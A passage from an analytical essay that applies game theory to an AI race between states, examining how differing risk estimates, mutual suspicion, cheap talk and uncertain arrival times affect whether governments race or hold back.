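*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more general version of this argument. Its players choose when to deploy a technology that could cause a catastrophe for all of them. Because everyone would suffer the same loss, the paper argues, the loss cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying, and the players race as if there were no danger. If that were right, two states' estimates of the size of the catastrophe wouldn't affect what they did, however much they disagreed.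 But a shared loss cancels out only if a player's own choice doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. If deploying sooner makes the catastrophe more likely, a player still has a reason for caution, even though the loss would be the same for everyone.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people follow a reckless rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the 338 participants knew the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group. The groups at 60 and 90 per cent behaved about the same. Participants' separately measured appetite for risk did not predict who would choose unsafe development, but the rival's last move did. For a participant who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This pattern was found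 only after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the paper warns against reading it as cause and effect. The setback also hit only a player who had taken risks, whereas the loss in the RAND model hits both countries.

### When a second racer adds danger

The pessimist follows because joining the race does not increase the danger. Suppose instead that both states think the danger doubles if both accelerate, from 10 to 20 in the optimist's view and from 25 to 50 in the pessimist's.

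| Own choice | Rival's choice | Optimist's expected payoff | Pessimist's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 51 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 40 | 10 |

The optimist still accelerates whatever the other state does. The pessimist now holds back regardless, since joining the race would reduce its payoff from 19 to 10. So the optimist races alone and expects a payoff of 66, which is more than it would get from mutual restraint. It would have welcomed an enforceable agreement to stop when both states were going to race, but now it would refuse one because it does better with only the pessimist holding back.

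The general condition follows from the same comparisons. Let c₁ be the expected loss if one state accelerates and c₂ the expected loss if both do. The optimist sets the pace for both if

- it believes that g is larger than c₁ and also larger than c₂ − c₁, so that it races whatever its rival does, and
- the pessimist believes that g is larger than c₂ − c₁, so that it joins.

In the RAND model, c₂ equals c₁, so the pessimist always joins and only the optimist's estimate matters. The variation in which disaster strikes only if the winner had accelerated is an intermediate case. There, the pessimist still joins if it estimates c at 25, but not if it estimates c above 53.3.

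In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a pessimistic state may also pause while an optimistic one races. Take equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ = 0.1, where the two boundaries for C, the cost of catastrophe, were about 1.6 and 8.9. If one state estimates C at 1 and the other at 9, the first races and the second pauses, each regardless of what the other does. The optimist then values its position at 0.57, compared with 0.50 if both had paused and 0.28 if the pessimist had raced too. The pessimist only slightly prefers pausing, which it values at −0.921, to racing, which it values at −0.925. Had it estimated C at 5, it would have raced. Disagreement about the danger can therefore produce Subversion even between evenly matched states, with no leader or laggard.

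A pessimist of this kind can also lead both states to pause. Suppose the less worried state puts C at 5 instead of 1. If both states put C at 5, they would be in a coordination game, and each might race because it suspected the other would. But a state at 5 doesn't need to trust a rival at 9, because it knows the rival will pause whatever it does, and its own best reply is to pause too. Mutual pausing becomes the only stable outcome, so these two states do better than two that agreed on 5. The RAND model cannot produce this result because no state in it ever holds back alone.

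### Could the two states persuade each other?

A government that openly disagrees with its rival should ask why the rival hasn't changed its mind. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence, because each treats the other's estimate as a clue to what the other has seen.

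For example, suppose the cost of acceleration, c, is 35 if the technology is hard to control and 0 if it is easy to control. Both governments initially think these are equally likely, so each estimates c at 17.5. Each then runs secret tests. The pessimist gets a result that is 2.5 times as likely if the technology is hard to control, which moves its odds to 5 to 2 and its estimate of c to 25. The optimist gets an equally strong result in the other direction, and its estimate falls to 10. If the governments share their results, the two cancel and both estimates return to 17.5. Since that is above 16, mutual restraint becomes stable. The governments could reach the same estimate without sharing the results, as long as each knew how the other's tests worked and believed the estimate the other announced.

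Suppose there were no secret tests and the governments started at those different odds. One may think that engineers eventually get most machines to do what they want, while the other expects a new kind of mind to behave in ways nobody foresaw. They have no evidence to exchange, and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because they have no common prior.

Whether governments differ in this way depends partly on how they formed their views. One defence of the common prior is that people who have lived through enough of the same events should have learned the same probabilities from them. This is plausible for insurers estimating the risk of fire, but much less so for superintelligence, which nobody has yet controlled or failed to control. Morris's 1995 case for allowing people different priors is therefore unusually strong here. But allowing them lets a modeller explain almost any behaviour by choosing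 suitable priors, which makes evidence of what people actually believe more important.

New evidence can still help states with different priors. Suppose a public test gives a result that is 2.5 times as likely if the technology is hard to control. The optimist's odds rise from 2:5 to 1:1, which raises its c to 17.5, and the pessimist's c rises to about 30. Although they are still far apart, the optimist would no longer break mutual restraint. The two governments don't have to agree, so a diplomat who wanted to stop the race should focus more on raising the optimist's estimate above 16 than on closing the gap.

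Governments may not know which kind of disagreement they have. Sharing the evidence is one way to find out, because any gap that remains must come from different priors or from doubts about the evidence. But sharing the results of a safety test may also reveal how capable the tested system is, and that information can make a race between closely matched and hostile states more dangerous.

### The most optimistic developer decides

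Honest mistakes can have the same effect as different priors. If any one of several developers can start the race, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger is the most likely to start it, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement of whether the action is worthwhile, the group will act more often than it should.

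Suppose the true value of c is 20, so breaking restraint is not worthwhile, and each developer's estimate of c is right on average but has a standard deviation of 5. A developer accelerates if its estimate is below 16, the gain from racing. If the errors are independent and the gain stays the same however many developers there are, the chance that at least one of them starts a race grows quickly as their number increases.

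| Number of developers | Chance that at least one accelerates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 91% |

None of these developers is biased or unusually reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. In the RAND model, one developer speeding up is enough to make the others speed up too.

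Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of a group defer to each other to some extent, for example by acting only if most of them favour it. A developer that is alone in thinking it safe to proceed should suspect that it is mistaken. But this advice is much less persuasive to a government that disagrees because of its priors, since it can attribute everyone else's caution to poor judgement. The paper's main cases also concern people who all want what is best for everyone. A state in a race also wants to win, so it has a motive to ignore the warning even when it understands it.

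### Different beliefs or different payoffs?

A state can race even if it isn't optimistic about the danger. If it puts c at 10, it may think disaster unlikely, or it may expect to suffer less than its rival if disaster happens. The racing gain can also differ between states. Suppose both states put c at 18, but one of them would get 0 from second place instead of 20. Its racing gain is (0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 20, so it accelerates and its rival follows, even though the two agree completely about the danger.

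*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes officials of this sort, who might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Showing them that the chance is in double digits would not change their decision, because they already believe it.

If two states hold different beliefs about the danger, at least one of them is mistaken, and better evidence might correct it. Both may be right if they differ in what they stand to lose. In either case, a payment from the pessimist to the optimist could make restraint stable. In the original example, the optimist gains only 6 by breaking mutual restraint, so paying it 7 for as long as it held back would be enough. The pessimist would then have 53, compared with 35 in a race. Racing alone would give it 51, so it would have no reason to break the bargain. The pessimist would need to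 be able to check that the optimist was holding back.

### Models with unlike players

Formal work on AI races has paid more attention to differences in capability and position than to differences in belief. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) proposed to study biased perceptions of risk. They expected teams that underestimate the danger to skip more precautions, and thought exaggerated fear could lead to needless regulation. The paper is a research agenda, and its preliminary model gives every team the same risk.

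The fuller model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), does too. Teams advance towards a prize over many rounds, and a team that skips precautions moves s times as fast as a safe one. If it always skips them, it loses everything with probability p. Teams copy others that have done well rather than calculating their best replies, so successful strategies spread. When the prize is close, the teams as a group are better off being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour prevails over unsafe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe development takes over even though it leaves the teams worse off.

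This model's payoffs can also show what would happen if two teams held different beliefs and did calculate their best replies. With s = 1.5 and a prize much larger than anything earned along the way, an optimist abandons mutual safety if it puts p below two-thirds. A pessimist then does the same unless it thinks disaster is almost certain. The optimist sets the pace, as in the RAND model, but here the reason is that a reckless team can at worst end up with nothing, and a careful team that loses the race gets almost nothing anyway.

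In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) used the same game but let the players differ only in their connections. They simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, each with a strategy of always being safe or always being unsafe. Developers raced against their neighbours in a network and sometimes copied the strategy of a neighbour that had earned more. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone raced everyone. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe development was much less common under most conditions. This difference nearly disappeared when they divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, which suggests that hubs matter because they take part in more races and so earn more.

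They then placed developers that would never abandon safety at the most connected points. When the prize was distant, one such developer at the largest hub usually made the entire population safe, even where faster development would have been better for society. When the prize was close, it took more of them, but converting the hubs still reduced unsafe development sharply.

In these simulations, a developer that never abandons safety acts like an extreme pessimist. Unlike the pessimist in the RAND model, it can change what others do, because hundreds of other developers copy whoever earns most. A race between two governments doesn't have hundreds of participants to copy each other, so the result is more relevant to companies and research groups. Even there, it concerns only who is connected to whom, since every developer in the simulations faces the same risk.

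### How far apart are real estimates?

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2025. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues put the usual median estimate for extinction at around 5 per cent. They base their own figure on this spread and on an earlier survey, in which researchers gave a 31 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. They set the risk created by a racing winner at 15 per cent, and both states in their model hold that estimate.

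We can add disagreement to the model by giving each state its own estimate of the risk and changing nothing else. Suppose a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as a safe victory is good, with equal states and σ = 0.1 as before. Whatever the other state does, a state then races if it puts the risk below about 1.8 per cent and pauses if it puts the risk above about 7.7 per cent.

| The two states' estimates of the risk | What they do |
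|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | Both pause |
| 10% and 1% | The more worried state pauses, the other races |
| 5% and 1% | Both race |

The size of the disagreement is a poor guide to its effect, since both states pause in the first row, where they are five percentage points apart, and both race in the last row, where they are four points apart. A serious researcher might give any of these three estimates.

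Researchers don't decide what states do, though, and neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a probability of catastrophe. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, but a government that puts c at 10 and one that puts it at 25 could both sincerely sign that. American public opinion is easier to measure. Roussel and colleagues report a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People with very different estimates of the danger could share that view, because it is about how much proof to demand.

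Officials' public statements are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn of falling behind competitors. An official who says this may think the danger is small, or may think it is large but that losing the race would be worse. A rival government would need to know which, because new evidence of danger might slow down the first official but probably not the second.

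## What changes when each state doubts the other's intentions?

Two states can agree that a race would be too dangerous and still race, because each suspects that the other is about to start. A government can often work out what its rival will do if it knows the rival's beliefs and payoffs, but otherwise it has to act on an estimate of how likely the rival is to race.

### How much suspicion is enough to start a race?

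In the running example, a state that puts the shared cost c at 25 should hold back only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too.

More generally, a state with a racing gain of g should accelerate if r, the probability that it gives to its rival accelerating, satisfies

r > 1 − g/c.

The more a state fears the technology, the more it can suspect the other state and still do better by holding back. When c is 17, it should hold back if r is below 6 per cent. That threshold rises to 60 per cent when c is 40 and to 90 per cent when c is 160.

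If both governments put c at 25 and the chance of the other racing at 40 per cent, both accelerate, and each gets 35 instead of 60. Each sees the other accelerate, as it feared, and cannot tell that the other also acted out of fear.

International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Yoder and Haynes describe it as conflict between states with benign intentions that wrongly distrust each other. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), traced it to the lack of any authority above states, which makes it hard even for states content with the status quo to get what they want. Weapons a state buys for its own protection also make its neighbours less safe. A faster AI programme does the same, because it looks much the same from abroad whether its purpose is to catch up or to dominate.

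Jervis described the dilemma as a coordination game. If both states prefer mutual restraint and both know it, why don't they hold back? Jervis's answer, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) note in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, was partly that leaders don't understand their situation. The economist Thomas Schelling had already asked, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), whether two rational players who fully understood their situation could still end up attacking because each one's fear fed the other's. He later illustrated the idea with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

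The burglar story combines several kinds of doubt. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities (mistrust) from an unclear view of its actions (misperception) and uncertainty about what it believes (misunderstanding). Misunderstanding alone can start a race in the running example. Suppose both states put c at 25, and each knows this about the other. But State 1 thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that State 2 wrongly takes it for an optimist with c at 10. If State 2 made this mistake, it would expect State 1 to race, and would therefore race itself. State 1 therefore puts r at 40 per cent or more. This is above its threshold of 36 per cent, so it accelerates, even though it has no doubt about what State 2 wants.

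### What happens when costs are private?

We have not yet explained where r comes from. To do so, we can assume that each state knows its own c but not its rival's. The following calculation uses the payoffs from Abraham and colleagues' model, to which we add these private costs. Each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other's. The costs might differ because the states hold different beliefs about the danger, or because one would suffer more in a disaster. The racing gain is still 16, and both states know this and how the costs are distributed.

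States with costs below 16 accelerate whatever they expect, so every state must allow at least a 16 per cent chance that its rival will race. At that level of suspicion, a state accelerates if its own cost is below 16/0.84, or about 19. But then 19 per cent of rivals race, which moves the dividing line to 19.8, and then to 19.9. The line settles where a state exactly on it has no preference between racing and holding back:

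cutoff × (1 − cutoff/100) = 16.

In one solution, the fifth of states with costs below 20 race and the rest hold back. Those with costs between 16 and 20 race only from fear, and would have held back if they had been sure their rival would too. Fear does limited damage here, because the chance that at least one of two states races rises only from 29 to 36 per cent.

The equation's other solution is 80, but that outcome is unstable. If states expected the cutoff to be slightly above 80, even more would race, until all of them did. If they expected it to be slightly below 80, the cutoff would fall back to 20. Everyone racing is also an equilibrium, because no state gains by holding back alone. States with costs from 0 to 100 can therefore end up either mostly restrained or all racing, depending on what they expect.

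If the costs run from 0 to 60 instead, the mostly restrained outcome disappears. States with costs below 16 make up 27 per cent of the total, so the dividing line moves to 21.8, then 25.1, then 27.5. It keeps rising until it passes 60 at the eleventh step, and everyone races. This is the only equilibrium, although the average cost is 30, nearly twice the racing gain. If both states were known to have a cost of exactly 30, each could hold back even if it saw up to a 47 per cent chance that its rival would race.

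The change is abrupt. The table shows how many states race in the most restrained equilibrium as the highest possible cost falls.

| Highest possible cost | Average cost | States that race whatever they expect | States that race in the most restrained equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 16% | 20% |
| 80 | 40 | 20% | 28% |
| 70 | 35 | 23% | 35% |
| 64 | 32 | 25% | 50% |
| 60 | 30 | 27% | 100% |

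Between the last two rows, the share of states that truly want to race rises by less than two percentage points, while the share that does race doubles. A government that watched only its rivals' aims would miss how close they were to a sharp increase in racing.

### Can a tiny chance of an aggressive rival be enough?

In that example more than a quarter of states were aggressive to begin with. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, in a different arms race, almost none need to be. Two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get zero. A state that builds pays a cost that only it knows, and gains a small amount µ if its rival is unarmed. A state that doesn't build loses a large amount d if its rival does. Only states whose building cost is below µ would arm against a rival that was certain to stay unarmed. (A low cost makes a state more aggressive here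 too, but the cost is the price of its own weapons, not a shared danger.)

If d = 10, µ = 0.1 and building costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, only 1.25 per cent of states are aggressive in the strict sense. But being caught unarmed is so bad that states with slightly higher costs arm as a precaution, which raises the share that arm to 2.8 per cent. States with still higher costs arm in response, and by the fifteenth step every state arms. A smaller µ only adds steps. This result requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition: for every possible cost, d times the share of states with lower costs must be at least as large as that cost. The condition fails if low-cost states are rare enough that a more peaceful state would risk staying unarmed, and some states can then remain unarmed if µ is small enough.

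This result doesn't carry over directly to the RAND model, where a state gains the same amount, g, by accelerating whether its rival is restrained or racing. If the temptation to break restraint is tiny, so is the harm of being left behind, and there is too little fear to drive the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström shrink the temptation without reducing that harm.

Many people who worry about an AI race think that fear is the larger of the two. Suppose a state that holds back while its rival accelerates loses a further 24, perhaps because a lone accelerator would have time to entrench its lead. Its payoff then falls from 19 to −5, while the other payoffs stay the same. At c = 25 the game is still a coordination game, but the suspicion a state can tolerate drops from 36 to 18 per cent. If costs are private and run from 0 to 100, universal racing is now the only equilibrium, so greater fear of losing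 can end restraint even when states are no greedier.

### Is it enough to trust a rival's motives?

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, has studied the same dilemma with models in which each state is one of two kinds. In his 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström summarise it, greedy states want war and security seekers want peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, so a small amount of mistrust doesn't spread. In his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd defines trust as a state's belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and asks how much trust cooperation requires.

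Restraint in the running example depends on there being only two kinds of state. Suppose 27 per cent of states have a cost of 10 and the other 73 per cent have a cost of 25. A state with a cost of 25 will hold back if it is at least 64 per cent sure that its rival will too. Since 73 per cent of states are of this kind, restraint among them is stable. When costs were spread from 0 to 60, the shares of aggressive and peaceful states were the same and the average cost was higher (30, compared with 21), yet every state raced. This happened because some peaceful states were only slightly more peaceful than the aggressive ones. Fear led them to race, which gave slightly more peaceful states reason to race too, and so on until all of them did.

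Trust in Kydd's sense is therefore not always enough to prevent a race. In the spread-out population, a state could correctly believe that its rival was probably peaceful and still expect it to race, because peaceful states were racing too. A diplomat who convinces a rival that their country does not want to dominate may achieve little if the rival thinks the country is frightened.

Kydd also concluded that rational states can fall into tragic spirals, in which both sides would have preferred restraint, but that most spirals are probably not tragic. Whether that holds in the running example depends on the spread of costs. With costs from 0 to 100, if at least one of two states races, there is an 18 per cent chance that both would have preferred mutual restraint and kept to it. In the other cases, at least one would have raced anyway. With costs from 0 to 60, the chance rises to 54 per cent.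 A race that has already started is therefore evidence of bad intentions when costs run from 0 to 100, but not when they run from 0 to 60, because every state then races.

### What can talk achieve?

If the trouble lies in what states believe about each other, they might simply tell each other that they want peace. The obvious difficulty is that an aggressive state would say the same, since every state is better off if its rival stays unarmed. Game theorists call statements that cost nothing and bind nobody cheap talk. (Signals that only a sincere state would pay for, and inspections that check what a state has done, raise separate questions.)

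Baliga and Sjöström found that cheap talk can still help. In their model, each state announces that it is a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to arm. They prove that a simple division, with tough states saying "hawk" and mild ones saying "dove", always leads to an arms race. Talk helps in an equilibrium where the toughest and the mildest states both say "dove" and only those in between say "hawk". The table shows what happens in this equilibrium.

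| | Rival very tough (says "dove") | Rival fairly tough (says "hawk") | Rival normal (says "dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough (says "dove")** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough state arms |
| **Fairly tough (says "hawk")** | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Normal (says "dove")** | Only the very tough state arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

Very tough states say "dove" to catch normal states unarmed. Fairly tough states say "hawk" because they can then always predict what their rival will do. They give up the chance of peace with a dove, but two hawks can safely choose not to arm. Normal states say "dove" because saying "hawk" would lead them into more arms races. Since the fairly tough states have identified themselves, any state that says "dove" is either very tough or normal. If very tough states are rare, a normal state can risk trusting a dove. As µ shrinks towards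 zero, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty almost to zero.

Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, a normal state is sometimes deceived, because a very tough state would never reveal itself. They see something like this pattern in history. Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" in 1913, and Germany rejected the idea. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement he never meant to keep, limiting his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed a test ban in 1963. These cases illustrate the types in the model but don't test it, since historians can classify a state as insincere only after it has broken its word.

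Talk also has to be believed, and there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores it. It works this well only if aggressive states are rare. With the RAND payoffs and costs from 0 to 60, 27 per cent of states would race regardless. The conditions for the same three-way division then have no solution, so talk of this sort could not prevent a race.

### Which of two stable outcomes should we expect?

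Knowing that a situation is a coordination game doesn't tell us which outcome will occur. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a way to choose between the possible outcomes, now known as the theory of global games. In their approach, both states face the same true danger rather than separate private costs, and each measures it with its own slightly inaccurate test.

Suppose states race if their test puts c below some cutoff. A state whose result falls exactly on the cutoff knows that its rival's result is close to its own, but not whether it is higher or lower, so it thinks the rival is as likely to race as not. At r = 0.5, racing is better if c is below 2g, which is 32. States with results below 16 would race at any level of trust. Starting from those states, by the same step-by-step reasoning as before, every state with a result below 32 races too.

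At c = 25, then, both states race, even though each state's tests show that mutual restraint would be better and that neither would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call racing risk dominant, which in a game like this means that it is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to race or show restraint. Small errors in the tests are enough to produce this result, because neither state can be sure that the other's tests gave the same number.

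In the RAND model, universal racing remains possible at any level of danger. The theory would normally predict restraint above 32, but the argument for that has to start from states so alarmed that they would hold back even if their rival raced, and the model has no such states. If disaster instead strikes only when the winner had accelerated, a state with c above 53.3 holds back whatever its rival does. The theory then makes a single prediction, that states race below 32 and hold back above it.

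The states in Carlsson and van Damme's model have almost identical information, whereas those in Baliga and Sjöström's have unrelated costs. According to Baliga and Sjöström, later work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin explains why both models can end with a single outcome, since either a great deal of independent variation or a very close correlation is enough. Real governments probably lie between the two, because they share much of the evidence about AI but differ in politics and tolerance for risk, so more than one outcome may remain possible for them.

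A public assessment of the danger can do more to support restraint than two private ones that reach the same figure. If both governments privately put c at 25, each may still fear that the other's figure is lower. If they publish a joint estimate of 25 that both accept, mutual restraint becomes a stable outcome again, though each still has to expect it of the other. This gives Abraham and colleagues a reason to ask for common knowledge of the risks, not just wider concern about them.

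### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue from the decisive military advantage that the case for racing assumes, without trying to estimate how dangerous superintelligence is. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be fatal to the state that built it.

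The same advantage would threaten the winning state from within, because whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A rival that foresaw its own defeat would also have reason to attack first. In the RAND model's terms, the prize (A − B) and the shared cost (c) grow together, so one cannot assume that the prize is huge and the shared cost modest.

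Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security above all. Such a state builds superintelligence only to avoid being at the mercy of another state that has it. If no other state is building it, the state has no reason to take the risk and break mutual restraint, so under this assumption only suspicion can start a race.

They illustrate how suspicion can change a decision with a hypothetical American example. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent, it would hold back. The United States in this example is in a trust dilemma with too little trust, but an outside observer could easily mistake it for a state determined to win.

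Katzke and Futerman argue that states need less confidence in each other's restraint as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so even rather imperfect verification would do. The weak point is that the confidence needed also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. The text implies that racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone 0, though the printed table appears to swap these two payoffs. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89 per cent likely to race. If being left behind is worth −100 instead of 0, that threshold falls to 7 per cent, even though the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is unchanged. A state that dreads being at a rival's mercy is closer to the second case.

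They also suggest that states could trust each other once each had shown that it was rational. That is true if each already knows what the other wants, but in the private-cost example every state is perfectly rational, and they all race when costs range from 0 to 60.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Someone can be deeply afraid of AGI and still think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because c includes only the danger that acceleration adds. If AGI is coming anyway and is about as dangerous at one speed as at another, c is small, and a state that slows down gives up part of its chance of winning for hardly any added safety. Abraham and colleagues list the link between speed and risk among the assumptions that may fail.

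A decisive military advantage also raises the racing gain, g. If coming second would mean subjugation, worth −100 instead of 20, then g is (0.5 − 0.3) × 200 = 40. At a shared cost of c = 25, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and c would have to exceed 40 to change it back. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage to support a larger c, but the same assumption increases g, so they have to show that c grows faster. Their case is stronger for a treaty that stops development than for one that only slows it, because if development stops, neither state has to fear coming second.

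States may also want more than security. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim would gain from racing even if it knew that its rival had stopped. The economic prize is another reason to race. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide, but only the part that the winner gets and the loser doesn't can add to g.

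### Payoffs or beliefs?

If a government would accelerate even when certain that its rival would hold back, the obstacle to restraint is its own payoffs, and no reassurance will remove it. If that certainty would lead it to hold back too, the obstacle is what it believes about its rival. The table applies this test to four common arguments for racing.

| Argument for racing | What it is about | What could weaken it |
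|---|---|---|
| "Going faster adds little danger." | The state's own payoffs (c is small) | Evidence that speed makes disaster more likely |
| "We must be the ones who win." | The state's own payoffs (g is large) | A smaller gap between coming first and coming second |
| "They will never stop." | Beliefs about the rival's choice | Evidence that the rival is holding back |
| "They think that we will never stop." | Beliefs about the rival's beliefs | Assurances that the rival has reason to believe |

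Public debate often mixes up what a rival will do, what one's own side would do, and how dangerous AI is. "If we don't build it, China will" is a claim about the rival's behaviour, and someone who makes it may or may not be willing to stop if China did. People who disagree about that claim may still agree about the danger. Two people who both expect China to race may disagree about whether a treaty could work, because one of them thinks the United States would break it.

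Other arguments belong in more than one row. The claim that losing would be intolerable describes a payoff, but its effect depends on which losses are intolerable. If second place is intolerable even after a slow race, the temptation to accelerate is strong and the game may be a prisoner's dilemma. If only being overtaken by a lone accelerator is intolerable, the game is still a coordination game, but each state needs much more confidence that the other will hold back before it will do so itself.

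The two diagnoses can also lead to opposite policies. Baliga and Sjöström recall that during the Cold War, those who blamed conflict on mutual distrust wanted the United States to be conciliatory towards the Soviet Union, while those who blamed it on aggressors wanted it to be tough. Being tough on a frightened rival can confirm its fears, and Katzke and Futerman say that talk of American superiority already gives China and Russia reason to worry. But a state that conciliates a rival that would race anyway loses its share of g. A government that sees its rival accelerate and concludes that the rival would have raced regardless will be right four times in five if costs range from 0 to 100, but only just over one time in four if they range from 0 to 60.

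## What changes when nobody knows when the technology will arrive?

Two states that trusted each other completely would still have to decide how long to hold back. The static model leaves out when AGI will arrive, but in the repeated version Abraham and colleagues also present, it might arrive this year or decades from now. A state's choice then depends on how soon it expects AGI, as well as on the prize and the danger.

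### A race that could end in any year

In the repeated game, the two countries choose a pace in every round, which we can treat as a year. AGI arrives in a given year with probability h, the arrival rate, and the countries then receive the payoffs of the static model. If it doesn't arrive, each gets a smaller interim payoff from that year's progress and they play again. (The RAND formulas use p for the chance that AGI does not arrive, so h is 1 − p.)

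In the simpler of two versions, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. On average, (1 − h)/h years pass without AGI, which is nine years if h is 10 per cent and one year if h is 50 per cent. A country that breaks mutual restraint changes its payoff on arrival by g − c, as before, but it also changes what it earns in each year of waiting. Let m be the interim advantage of caution, meaning how much more a country earns in a year of mutual restraint than in a year of accelerating alone. (Earlier, m stood for decisiveness, which plays no part here.) Mutual restraint is stable if

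(1 − h)/h × m > g − c.

At the lower shared cost, c = 10, the difference g − c is 6. If m is 1, restraint is stable only if the countries expect to wait more than six years, so h must be below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. A country whose rival is already racing gives up the full racing gain of 16 by holding back. If caution still earns it an extra 1 a year, holding back alone is worthwhile only if the expected wait is longer than 16 years, so h must be below 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

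| Arrival rate (h) | Average years without AGI | Game when c = 10 and m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 9 | Coordination game |
| 5% | 19 | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |

The static model is the case h = 1, where AGI arrives in the first round and interim payoffs never matter. The same prize and danger can therefore produce three different games, depending only on how long the countries expect to wait for AGI.

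### Does caution pay in the meantime?

All of this depends on m being positive, and Abraham and colleagues give no evidence that it is. A cautious country might earn more in the interim because it spends less on a crash programme, has fewer accidents and puts more effort into using the AI it already has. But a country that accelerates should have better systems to sell and use.

The limited evidence supports the second possibility, at least for companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, reports that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The comparison uses revenue rather than profit, and other things changed over the same period, so it doesn't establish the sign of m for a whole country.

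If m is negative, a long expected wait makes restraint harder. Suppose c is 25, so the static game is a coordination game, but a country earns 1 more per year by accelerating alone. Breaking mutual restraint costs it 9 when AGI arrives, so it accelerates if the expected wait is more than nine years. A government that believed AGI was far away would then have more reason to race than one that expected it soon.

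The repeated game also assumes that acceleration affects who develops AGI but not when. If acceleration also brings AGI sooner, restraint delays it, and the delay can be valuable even when caution earns nothing extra per year. Suppose a country earns 1 a year at either pace, and h, the yearly chance that AGI arrives, is 8 per cent if both countries hold back and 20 per cent if either accelerates. Mutual restraint then gives the country 11.5 interim years on average instead of 4. The extra years are worth 7.5, which is more than the 6 it would gain on arrival by breaking restraint. The delay favours restraint only if the years before AGI are good ones and the country doesn't much mind waiting for the prize.

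### What the threat of retaliation adds

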